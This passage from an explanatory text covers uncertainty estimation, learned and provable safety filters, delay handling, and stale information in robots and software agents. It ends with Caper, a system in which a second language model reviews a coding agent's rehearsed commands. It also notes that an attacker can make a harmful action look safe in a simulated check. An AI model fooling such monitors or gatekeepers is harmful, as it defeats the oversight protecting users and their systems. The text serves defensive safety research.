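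P(person | no detection) = 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.855) ≈ 0.023

The robot's *belief state* is now 0.023 for a person and 0.977 for an empty doorway. A belief state is a probability distribution over possible states of the world, given what the agent has observed.

A planner that keeps only the most likely state treats the doorway as empty and calculates no risk from pushing. If hitting someone counts as a loss of 1,000, a planner that uses the whole belief state calculates an expected loss of about 23 from pushing. If waiting until the doorway is certain to be clear counts as a loss of 5, this second planner will wait, even though the doorway is almost certainly empty.

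A second reading with no detection would lower the probability to 0.0049 and the expected loss to 4.9, just under the loss from waiting, so the robot would push. This calculation assumes the two readings fail independently. If the person is standing in the sensor's blind spot, the second reading will miss them too, and the probability should stay at 0.023.

Learned models handle this less explicitly. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes Dreamer's latent state as a belief state, because it summarises past observations and actions and includes a random part. No one programs the door calculation into Dreamer, so the network keeps the possibility of a person only if doing so helped it predict images or rewards in training. Even then, the planner has to draw enough samples. If the probability of a person is 0.023, thirty independent rollouts will all show an empty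 doorway about half the time.

### Estimating ignorance

A common way to estimate a model's ignorance is to train an ensemble, which is a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The models usually agree about situations that are common in the data and disagree about rare ones.

A planner has to distinguish disagreement among its models from randomness in the outcome. Suppose four models predict whether a robot will fall. If each gives a probability of 50%, they agree that the outcome is random. If two give 100% and two give 0%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty now comes from missing knowledge. One way to tell these cases apart is to subtract the average uncertainty of the individual predictions from the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. In bits, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0 in the first case and 1 − 0 = 1 in the second. *Uncertainty-aware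 Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a version of this difference for latent states.

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, discourage a policy from exploiting the model's errors in unfamiliar situations by penalizing uncertainty. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the model's uncertainty is high. MOReL ends the simulated run with a large penalty once the models in its ensemble disagree by more than a set amount.

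The right penalty depends on how many options the planner compares. In the woodland example, each path really takes 15 minutes and the road takes 12, but the estimates for the paths have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Among ten paths, the lowest estimate averages about 10.4 minutes, so a penalty of 3 minutes is usually enough to make the robot take the road. Among a hundred, the lowest estimate averages about 7.5 minutes, and the same penalty is too small. But a larger penalty can also rule out an unfamiliar path that really is faster, and the robot won't learn this if it never tries the path.

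*Conformal prediction* can set such limits from data. Suppose a builder records the largest prediction error in each of 99 crossings not used in training, sorts the 99 numbers from smallest to largest, and uses the 95th as the limit. If a new crossing comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so it exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 5%. This bound holds even for a bad model, though the limit will then be wide. It no longer holds when the conditions change, for example if all 99 crossings were in summer and the new one is in frost.

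Seo and colleagues use this method to decide how much disagreement marks a prediction as unfamiliar. They calibrate the threshold only on familiar recordings because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. The guarantee therefore covers only false alarms in familiar situations, and an unknown number of unfamiliar situations may go undetected.

### When the models agree and are wrong

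An ensemble whose members make the same mistake will show little disagreement. Berger and colleagues found a systematic case of this in Dreamer-type models on four simulated tasks. They rolled the models forward 50 steps, then executed the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement among five predictors was high at first but soon fell to the level seen for familiar states, while the error in the body positions kept growing.

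Their explanation is that the rollout drifts toward parts of the latent space that were common in training, where all the predictors agree. The evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots, which they describe as observations, not definitive findings. The effect on rewards is clearer. The models systematically predicted more reward than the actions earned, probably because the trained policy does well in the familiar regions.

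On the footbridge, a rollout that starts on frosted planks might turn into an ordinary dry crossing after a few steps. A planner that uses the highest disagreement along the rollout, instead of the average, would detect this. It would still miss errors in rollouts that start from familiar states, where Berger and colleagues found that disagreement stayed low while errors built up.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, report more encouraging results. They trained a 350-million-parameter Dreamer 4-type model on simulated control tasks and looked for signs that a prediction was about to go wrong. One sign is a predicted latent state that changes when the software decodes it into an image and encodes it again. Another is an estimate that keeps shifting during the denoising steps, and a third is a prediction that depends heavily on the starting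 noise. Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each sign's correlation with rollout error was about 0.80 in absolute value.

The raw signals were less useful because fast-moving scenes raised all of them, so Hansen and Wang had to divide each by the usual amount of motion. Their sequences were only 24 frames long and came from tasks in the training set, so the result doesn't contradict what Berger and colleagues found in longer rollouts.

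These signals can also guide data collection. On ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang's planner scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 before it had any data from those tasks, while random actions scored 0.12. The researchers then used the signals to steer the system toward situations where its predictions seemed likely to fail. Retraining on 50 such runs per task raised the score to 0.33. Recordings of experts or of human play raised it to 0.36, so the system gained much of the benefit without a skilled demonstrator. These figures are rough because each task had only three test episodes. *MEND* (2026) identifies the part of the image where a prediction looks wrong, so that the system can correct that part or save the case for retraining.

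### Can the robot still stop?

A *safety filter* checks each proposed action before the robot executes it and replaces any that look dangerous. Filters built on latent states usually have three parts: a classifier that detects failure, a value function that estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure, and a policy that supplies backup actions.

The classifier alone reacts too late. Suppose the robot is 0.8 metres from the end of the planks, moving toward it at 2 metres per second, with a friction of 0.2. Nothing has gone wrong yet. But even if the robot brakes at once it will slide 1.02 metres, or 0.22 metres too far. The value function takes this into account:

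V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here ℓ(z) is the safety margin in the present state z, and z′ is the state that follows action a. V is the smallest margin along the best future still available. If the margin is the distance to the edge, the present margin is 0.8 but V is −0.22, which means the robot can no longer avoid falling.

The filter predicts the state after the proposed action and compares that state's value with a threshold, say 0.2. If the action would leave the robot 1.3 metres from the edge at the same speed, the value is 0.28 and the filter allows the action. At 1.2 metres the value is 0.18 and the filter brakes instead.

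Nobody can read a distance directly from a latent space, so people label recorded images as failures or not, and a network learns the margin from those labels. The value function and the backup policy then learn from rollouts of the world model, so they inherit its errors. For example, a model that still used the friction of dry wood would give the robot at 0.8 metres a value of 0.46 and let it continue.

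Seo and colleagues therefore count unfamiliar predictions as failures too. They tested this on a simulated arm that has to pull out the middle block of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and ignorance | 72% | 20% | 8% |
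| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last filter treats randomness and missing knowledge as the same kind of uncertainty. It had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished, because it also avoided situations that were merely noisy. Even the best version failed in a fifth of the trials. Seo and colleagues note that predictions can also be wrong in familiar situations.

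A filter can adjust the proposed action instead of replacing it with the backup action. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that considers only actions that keep the value from dropping too fast, and chooses the one closest to the proposed action. If the backup action would leave a value of 0.5, for example, the chosen action might have to leave at least 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. This works only if the value falls gradually as danger approaches. An ordinary classifier's output jumps at the boundary of failure, so Nakamura and colleagues trained theirs to change smoothly. They also trained the value function on the task policy's actions, which a cautious backup policy would rarely try.

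They tested the filter on a real arm picking up an open bag of sweets, with 20 trials from each of three starting arrangements. Without a filter, the arm succeeded in 38% of trials and spilled the sweets in 62%. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm stalled in 62% of trials. The gradual filter also prevented every spill and raised success to 80%. It has no formal guarantee, and it depends on the task policy being able to continue from wherever the correction leaves the arm.

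### Using the error itself

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a test case in which an ensemble fails. A simulated car drove through a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's models had all learned from the same recordings, and they disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it. Seo and colleagues' filter let the car hit an obstacle.

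After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures the prediction error directly by comparing the latent state the model predicted with the one encoded from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then runs a gradient search for the state within that radius that has the lowest safety value. The filter then acts as if that state were the true one. In the slippery zone, the errors rose, the radius grew and the filter steered away in time.

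The filter adjusts the radius so that about one error in five exceeds it. The share of past errors allowed outside the radius, α, starts at 0.2. Each error beyond the radius lowers α by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and each error within it raises α by 0.01. These changes balance when one error in five falls outside. A cap keeps the search from including states too far from the prediction to be realistic.

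In 480 runs on a real arm, the researchers replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In familiar conditions, all the filters tested rescued many failed attempts. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato out, the new filter and the ensemble-based one still rescued most attempts, while two others largely failed. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter rescued twice as many attempts as the next best. In simulation, the ensemble-based filter had the fewest failures under changed conditions, but it often stalled the arm.

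Cao and Bansal also prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is loose. With the settings for their simulated arm, the error could exceed the radius in up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run and up to 32% in a 1,000-step run. The bound holds with 95% probability if the run resembles the calibration runs. It limits prediction errors, not accidents, and Cao and Bansal claim no formal guarantee of safety.

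Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, describe a controller that plans over a belief state and widens its safety margins in proportion to the surprise of the last observation. Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that observation. An observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6, so the margin after the second is more than forty times as wide as after the first. They tested the controller only in simulation.

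Both methods can respond only after something unexpected happens. On the bridge, the robot has to slip a little, somewhere it can still recover, before it can become more careful.

### Facts that the latent state leaves out

A belief state can include only variables that the model represents. An engineer who writes a simulator of a stove will include temperature, so a robot using the simulator can track a range of possible temperatures even without a thermometer. A network that learns its state representation from camera images may have no variable for temperature.

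Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested how partial observability affects safety filters. In their first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

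A routine accuracy test would have done little to reveal the camera's weakness, because most moments in the recordings were safe and a classifier could score well by nearly always answering "safe". A simple classifier on the camera's embedding was right about safety 87% of the time, compared with 97% for infrared. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe moments equal weight, the camera's accuracy fell to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. They also estimated that the camera removes at least 22% of the uncertainty about safety and infrared at least 80%.

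They then trained a model that received only camera images but had to predict the infrared images too. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, even though the robot had no infrared camera. It still couldn't measure the temperature, so it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. The extra training seems to have taught the model that lifting the pan keeps the wax from overheating, which the model trained only on camera images had failed to learn.

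In the second experiment, the arm tipped an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. The camera shows a spill clearly once it has happened, but not whether one is coming. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model with a touch sensor on the gripper did so for only one such movement.

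Kim and colleagues used those spills to set a threshold for each model by conformal prediction, aiming to let through 12% of spills. If the predicted probability of a spill reached the threshold, the arm stopped pouring. They then ran 50 new trials with each kind of bottle:

| Sensors | Threshold | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
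| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the two filters equally safe with a full bottle. But it couldn't give the camera-only filter the fact it lacked, so that filter also had to block most harmless movements.

### Needless refusals

Sometimes the camera records the relevant fact but the encoder discards it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many needless refusals this causes. They group recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

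Suppose there are 100 safe actions: 40 in a cell with no unsafe actions, 50 in a cell with two and 10 in a cell with eight. To refuse all ten unsafe actions, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both mixed cells, including the 60 safe actions in them. The overlap is therefore 60%. Mootz and colleagues prove that no filter of this kind can refuse fewer safe actions without accepting at least one of the recorded unsafe ones.

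A trained classifier can do better because it can distinguish between situations within a cell. But if a safe situation and an unsafe one have exactly the same latent state, no filter that depends only on that state and the action can separate them.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs for a safety filter in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball around walls and a block that moves between episodes. The block appears in the images but not in the ball's measured position and speed. In the first design, the filter uses the planner's own latent state. In the second, safety labels also help train the world model. In the third, the filter has a separate encoder that learns from the safety labels alone. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

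| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions involving the block, accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner reached 72% of its goals without any filter, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate encoder prevented most of these collisions without reducing the share of goals reached. It allowed more wall contacts than the other filters (6% compared with at most 1%), partly because those filters stopped the ball so often.

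The column for the block also shows a weakness of the 2% guarantee. The guarantee holds on average over all unsafe actions, most of which involved walls, so a filter can meet it while missing 15% of the dangers that its latent state leaves out. Mootz and colleagues confirmed the cause with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state classified the action the same way in both scenes of every pair, while the separate encoder's filter classified it correctly in both scenes in 86% of pairs.

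These results come from one maze and one world model, and the calibration used random actions instead of the planner's own. A separate encoder wouldn't have helped with the wax, since an encoder can recover only what the sensors record. The builder of the delivery robot can run the same test with pairs of photographs of the bridge, wet and dry, taken from the same spot. The robot needs another encoder if the images differ but the latent states don't, and another sensor if the images look the same.

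### Proving safety in a written model

All of these filters are learned, and none has a proof that the robot won't fall. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes adding two components to a world model to obtain such a proof. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

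The model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where possible, it should allow too many outcomes rather than too few. For the bridge, it could leave out the colour of the planks and allow any friction coefficient from 0.1 to 0.7. At 1 metre per second and the lowest friction, the robot slides 0.51 metres after braking. If it always brakes at least 0.6 metres before the end of the planks, a verifier can prove that it stops in time for every friction in the range.

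Such a proof often rests on a certificate, a function that is hard to find but easy to check. Here it could be the distance to the edge minus the longest possible braking distance. If the robot's rules keep that number positive, the robot can't go over the edge. The value in a safety filter is much the same kind of function, but a latent filter learns it from imagined runs, while the verifier checks the certificate against written rules for every allowed state.

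The British research funding agency ARIA has pursued this approach since 2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. One aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had called off a funding round for specialised AI because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

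The programme has since narrowed its political aims and widened its technical ones. In the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million set aside for specialised AI went to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Dalrymple has moved to an advisory role, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

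The main objection is that a proof is only as reliable as its model. If frost lowers the friction to 0.05, the robot slides 1.02 metres from the same speed and ends up in the stream. The proof is still valid, but its model did not include frost. A missing rule like this can be as hard to notice as the omitted tiebreak in the chess-like game. The specification can also be incomplete, for example if it forbids falling but not blocking the bridge for an hour.

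Ammann accepts much of this. As proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine with care. The programme is therefore funding tools that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Part of the reply to the objection is that an engineer can read and dispute an assumption such as "friction is at least 0.1". The approach also suits some subjects better than others. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the connections that control power grids and water systems. People wrote the software and the protocols, so a model of them can be close to complete, and more so than a model of wet wood, though the hardware may still behave unexpectedly.

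Ammann also proposes checking, while a system is running, whether new observations still fit the mathematical model. For example, the robot could brake from half a metre per second as it approaches the bridge. If the coefficient of friction is at least 0.1, as the proof assumes, the robot should slide no more than 13 centimetres. If it slides 26 centimetres, the assumption is false and the robot should take the road. The test takes a few seconds, but it won't detect frost that begins halfway across the bridge.

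## Acting on late information

A planner always acts on old information, because the world keeps changing while the planner senses, computes and moves. A camera image may take time to arrive, the planner may need time to compare its options, and a brake may respond some time after it receives a command. The model itself may also be out of date if the world has changed since its training.

### Six metres of road

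Suppose a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second takes an image of a parked lorry 36 metres ahead. The image takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, planning takes another 0.1, and the brakes respond 0.1 seconds after the command. In those 0.3 seconds the vehicle moves 6 metres, so it starts to brake 30 metres from the lorry.

Stopping from a speed v within a distance d takes a deceleration of v²/(2d). At 20 metres per second, a planner that uses the 36-metre distance in the image calculates 400/72, or 5.6 metres per second squared. Only 30 metres are left, so a vehicle braking at that rate hits the lorry at 8.2 metres per second. A planner that uses the predicted position calculates 400/60, or 6.7 metres per second squared, which is enough to stop in time.

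That prediction assumes that the vehicle holds its speed. If the planner sends a command every 0.1 seconds, three earlier commands control the brakes before the new plan takes effect. If all three apply light braking of 2 m/s², the vehicle will be travelling at 19.4 m/s when the new plan starts, and a deceleration of 6.3 m/s² is enough. The image is the same in both cases, so the planner also needs to know the earlier commands.

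The standard repair is to add the pending commands to the state and roll the model forward through them. If s is the last observed state, f the model and a₁, a₂ and a₃ the pending commands, then

ŝ₁ = f(s, a₁)  ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₂)  ŝ₃ = f(ŝ₂, a₃)

and the planner starts its search from ŝ₃.

A longer delay means more unchecked predictions, and more time for something unexpected to happen. Suppose the lorry is moving and slows by 4 metres per second every second, while the model predicts that it will keep its speed. The error in the predicted position quadruples each time the delay doubles, from 0.18 metres after 0.3 seconds to 0.72 after 0.6 and 2.88 after 1.2.

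A robot's own movement is usually easier to predict than its surroundings. *VLASH* (2025) predicts where a robot arm will be after the pending commands, but still gives the policy the old camera image. According to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), adding up the commands works if each one is a change of position, but is only approximate if the commands set speeds or forces. *FutureRTC* (2026) also updates the visual features, shifting them to match the robot's motion and filling in what has come into view.

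### Observations out of order

When delays are random, an older image can arrive after a newer one. The older image may still matter, for example if it shows a cyclist who is hidden behind a van in the newer one. A planner that keeps only the newest image discards the older one and has no record of the cyclist.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts Dreamer to handle observations that arrive late. The agent starts from the last step before the first missing observation and works forward one step at a time. It uses the encoder where an observation has arrived and the dynamics model's prediction where one is missing. When a missing observation arrives, the agent repeats the calculation from the step that observation belongs to. For training, it waits until all the observations of an episode have arrived and puts them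 in order, so the model learns from a correct record.

They tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 steps per episode and delays of about 20 steps. The comparison was an agent that treated the newest available image as current:

| Task | Newest image only | Delay-aware Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 12% | 91% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% |
| Slide a plate | 5% | 45% |
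| Reach a point | 25% | 100% |

With delays of at most 5 steps, the simple agent did about as well on every task except sliding the plate, so the added complexity isn't always worthwhile. On six simulated bodies whose full state the agent could observe, the method had the highest average return in 7 of 12 combinations of body and delay. It fell far behind in some of the others. For example, on the cheetah with delays of up to 20 steps, it scored 2,959, while an older method scored 4,243.

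Sensors can also report at different rates. If a wheel-speed reading is 0.01 seconds old and a camera image is 0.2 seconds old, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second has moved 0.2 metres since the wheel-speed reading and 4 metres since the image. *World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations* (Anand, Anand and Vishe, 2026) tested what timing information a model needs when sensors report at different rates. The simulated sensors reported every step, every 5 steps or every 10, and the model kept each sensor's last reading until the next one arrived. One version received only these readings, another also received each reading's age, and a third also received the time until the next reading.

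Giving the models the time until the next reading made no measurable difference to their predictions, because a sensor that only measures the world doesn't change what happens next. Even giving them the age of each reading raised the average score in only 7 of 18 comparisons. The models were also given the last 32 steps, so they may have been able to work out the age from repeated values.

The schedule did matter when a reading also triggered an action. In another test, a held command took effect only when a certain sensor updated. In two simulated worlds that differed only in the time of that update, the true speeds differed by as much as 9.14. The model that was given the update schedule predicted a difference of 7.31, and the one that was given only the ages of the readings predicted 3.02. A builder should therefore give the model the schedule if the schedule controls when something happens.

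### Commands that take effect at the wrong time

Wen, Chen and colleagues studied controllers whose commands arrived late, out of order or not at all in *Mind the Execution Gap* (October 2026). They found that these faults cause different errors in TD-MPC2, which searches for a plan at every step, and in DreamerV3, which runs a trained policy on a recurrent memory.

When commands are delayed, TD-MPC2 predicts the result of one sequence of actions while the body carries out another. The researchers tried giving the planner several facts about the delay. Only the exact sequence that the body would carry out helped, and only when the planner used it to predict the next states. Using that sequence just to score the plan had no benefit, and neither did supplying the action now in effect or the list of waiting commands.

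A real controller can't know that sequence in advance, but it can make its predictions come true more often. TD-MPC2 normally sends only the first action of each plan. The repaired version sends the whole plan, and if the next message is late, the motor continues with the newest plan it has. Averaged over three simulated bodies and four kinds of disruption, the controller kept 28% of its undisturbed return when it sent single actions and 73% when it sent whole plans. An existing buffering method kept 72%, so most of the gain comes from having a plan to continue with rather than from how the buffer works.

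DreamerV3's memory records the command it sent as the cause of what it observes next, even if the body was still carrying out an earlier one. Having the motor report which action it applied corrects this error. The correction raised the return, as a percentage of the undisturbed return, by 13 points under random delays, 18 with lost messages and 19 with reordering. It made almost no difference with a fixed delay of one or two steps.

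The same study gives some evidence on models that are out of date. The researchers trained versions of TD-MPC2 on a simulated walker with different delays, then changed the delay. These are the average returns when the controller sent single actions:

| Delay in training | No delay | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 965 | 603 | 306 | 194 |
| Always two steps | 118 | 373 | 512 | 379 |
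| Random | 896 | 812 | 558 | 337 |

The controller trained on a two-step delay did worst when the delay disappeared. Sending whole plans made it worse still, reducing its return at a two-step delay from 512 to 39, probably because it had already learned to compensate for the delay. Training on random delays was much safer, and even gave better results at a two-step delay than training on exactly that delay. Karamzade and colleagues also found that an agent trained on delays of 0 to 20 steps improved when delays became shorter and got only slightly worse when they became longer.

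Both experiments changed only the timing, so they don't show how well a model works when the tyres are worn. An outdated model can be dangerous even with fresh images. If ageing brakes raise the vehicle's total delay from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, it travels 10 metres before braking while its model still predicts 6, and it hits the parked lorry at 7.3 metres per second. The builder can detect this by comparing logged predictions with what happened, because random errors would fall on both sides of the prediction, whereas this vehicle is always 4 metres further on.

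### A slow, accurate model or a fast, rough one

The choice between a slow, accurate model and a fast, less accurate one depends on how quickly the relevant part of the scene can change. Suppose one model locates an object to within 0.1 metres but takes 0.5 seconds, while another locates it to within 0.5 metres and takes 0.05 seconds. For a parked car, the slow model is better. But a pedestrian who might step off the kerb at 1.5 metres per second can move 0.75 metres while the slow model runs, for a total error of up to 0.85 metres. With the fast model, the total error is at most 0.58 metres.

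*RT-HCP* (El Asri, Laiche and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on a real pendulum hanging from a motorised arm, which had to swing the pendulum upright and balance it. The motor needed a command every 20 milliseconds, so a planner that took longer had to send enough commands at once to last until its next plan was ready.

| Method | Time per decision | Fewest commands per plan | Average time to swing up |
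|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, a policy with no model | 16 ms | 1 | 2.45 s |
| TD-MPC, a learned model | 47 ms | 3 | 2.28 s |
| PETS, an ensemble of learned models | 156 ms | 8 | never |
| RT-HCP, equations with a learned correction | 36 ms | 2 | 1.67 s |

PETS predicted the pendulum's motion better than TD-MPC but never got it upright. El Asri and colleagues attribute this to its slow planning. That is plausible, though the planning was slow partly because PETS had no estimate of the value beyond the end of its rollout and so needed a longer horizon. RT-HCP's equations made it both the most accurate method and the fastest planner. It reached the reward needed for the task after 20 minutes of practice, compared with 33 for TD-MPC and 53 for TD3. These results come from one training run per method.

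Speed is an even bigger problem for large language models. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 100 small games that keep moving while the model reasons, such as typing a code on a rotating keyboard. At its highest reasoning effort, the model solved 9% at normal speed, 57% when the games ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused for each decision. Raising the effort from low to the highest setting increased its score from 58% to 66% on versions of the games that needed no quick reactions, but only from 8% to 9% in real time. Real-time scores also depend on how fast a company's servers run the model, so *Realtime-Bench* (2026) advances its games by a fixed amount for each token the model produces.

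A builder can also combine a slow model for decisions that can wait with a fast one for corrections. When Astra could run code, it wrote scripts that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, and its real-time score rose from 9% to 31%. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, found that combining quick reactions with longer planning consistently beat either alone in three games. Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, started with a robot policy that outputs long sequences of actions and added a small network that adjusts each action using the newest image. In a test where the robot used 40 actions from each sequence before switching to the next, with a delay of 10 steps, the network raised success on simulated tasks from 64% to 84%.

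### When a file, price or permission changes

Software agents face the same problem. An agent may read a file, a price or a permission, reason for ten seconds, and act after someone else has changed it. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error.

Suppose a stock record lists 10 items and two agents read it. One sells 3 and writes 7. The other sells 4 and, still relying on the 10, writes 6, although only 3 items remain. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) calls this pattern stale generation.

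A *version check* gives the record a version number that increases with every change. Each agent tells the database to save its new value only if the version number is still the one the agent read. The database rejects the second write, so the second agent reads the record again, gets 7 and writes 3. This works only if the database checks the version and saves the value as one indivisible operation, because otherwise another write could come between the two. A shop can handle prices the same way by accepting an order that is valid only up to $600.

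A *lock* stops everyone else from changing the record until the agent has finished. This suits programs that need the record for only a few milliseconds. If twenty agents each hold the lock for ten seconds while they reason, the last one waits more than three minutes. Locks also need a time limit in case an agent crashes. A slow agent may exceed that limit, so its write still needs a version check.

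*Re-reading* just before acting is the easiest method to add, but it leaves a gap between the reading and the action. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten web-browsing agents on 14 pages that changed between looking and clicking. In one case, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. All ten agents failed when prices or stock changed and when login codes expired, but the three that selected page elements by name instead of by screen coordinates avoided clicking the wrong element when the layout moved.

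The researchers then had one agent's software watch the page during planning and cancel the action if anything relevant had changed. This check cut wrong actions from all 14 cases to none, with each case run ten times. Telling the agent to be careful had no effect. The check shortened the gap between observing the page and acting from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. If a price changes at random about once a minute, the chance of a change within that gap falls from 15% to 0.2%. The test did not measure how many tasks the agent finished, and a page with rotating advertisements could trigger many needless cancellations.

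Lilienthal and Hong shortened the gap by combining the check and the action into one tool call. (Their paper, *Mind the Gap* (2025), is unrelated to the two-level planning paper of the same title.) In a simulated workplace chat, the gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Rewriting the users' requests to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of such plans from 55 to 53 out of 66.

A language model also keeps old text in its context, the text it works from, and may use it again much later. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, changed files after agents had read them and counted how many of 40 answers matched the current files:

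| What happens after a change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The agent gets an alert | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent must view the change before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Software updates or removes the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Alerts worked mainly when the agent reread the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it did so after an alert, and in 6 of the 22 where it did not. Updating the text automatically also used the fewest tokens of the four methods. The software detected changes by comparing fingerprints computed from the file's contents, but it monitored only edits made through one tool.

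These checks work only for information that the software knows the agent used. *S-Bus* (2026), a system that checks versions when an agent saves its work, could directly observe only 26% of what agents read in one set of programming tasks. The conclusions an agent draws from what it reads are harder to track. If an agent reads a price of $500 and notes that the budget covers two tickets, updating the price to $700 leaves the note unchanged. Liu and colleagues' software doesn't revise such notes or plans, so the agent has to redo any reasoning based on the old price.

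## Planning in software: previews, predicted outcomes and accidents

Even an agent with up-to-date information may not know what a command will do. Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, to delete a project's old build files and compile the program again. The usual command is `make clean && make`, but a project file called the Makefile determines what it deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects where an agent proposes this command. In one, it deletes only the build folder, which the next compilation recreates, but in the other it deletes the source code and the record of every earlier version.

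### Four ways to find out

The agent can run the command in a copy of the project and look at what changed. This shows the command's real effects, even when it runs a compiled program whose code the agent can't read. But a copy rarely contains everything the command can reach. If the command charges a credit card, the test must either block the charge, which hides what would have happened next, or let it through and spend real money. A command that depends on the time or on chance may also behave differently on the next run.

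Some tools offer a preview, often called a dry run, but many don't. `make -n clean` lists the commands that `make` would run, so it would reveal an instruction to delete the source folder. But if the Makefile calls a script, the preview shows only the script's name. A preview contains only what the tool's author thought to include.

A language model can predict an action's result without running it in a copy of the system. This works even for actions that can't be tested beforehand, but the model may lack a fact about the real machine. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleanup script that takes a folder's location from a system setting. The model predicts that the setting points to the project, as it would on the servers where such scripts often run. On the agent's machine the setting is empty, so the script deletes system programs. An attacker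 can also manipulate a simulated environment so that a harmful action looks safe.

The last option is to act and then check what happened. The check shows the actual outcome rather than a predicted one, and it usually takes little effort. This is fine for editing a file that has a backup, but checking can't undo an email sent to the wrong person.

### Rehearsing in a copy

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that tests each command before accepting its effects. Caper takes a snapshot of the isolated environment that holds the project, turns off the network and runs the command. It records the files the command changes, the passwords and other protected data it reads, the text it prints and the connections it attempts. A second language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changed copy becomes the real project, so the command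 doesn't have to run again. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

To measure what the report adds, they made 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a harmless twin that differs only in the tool's code.

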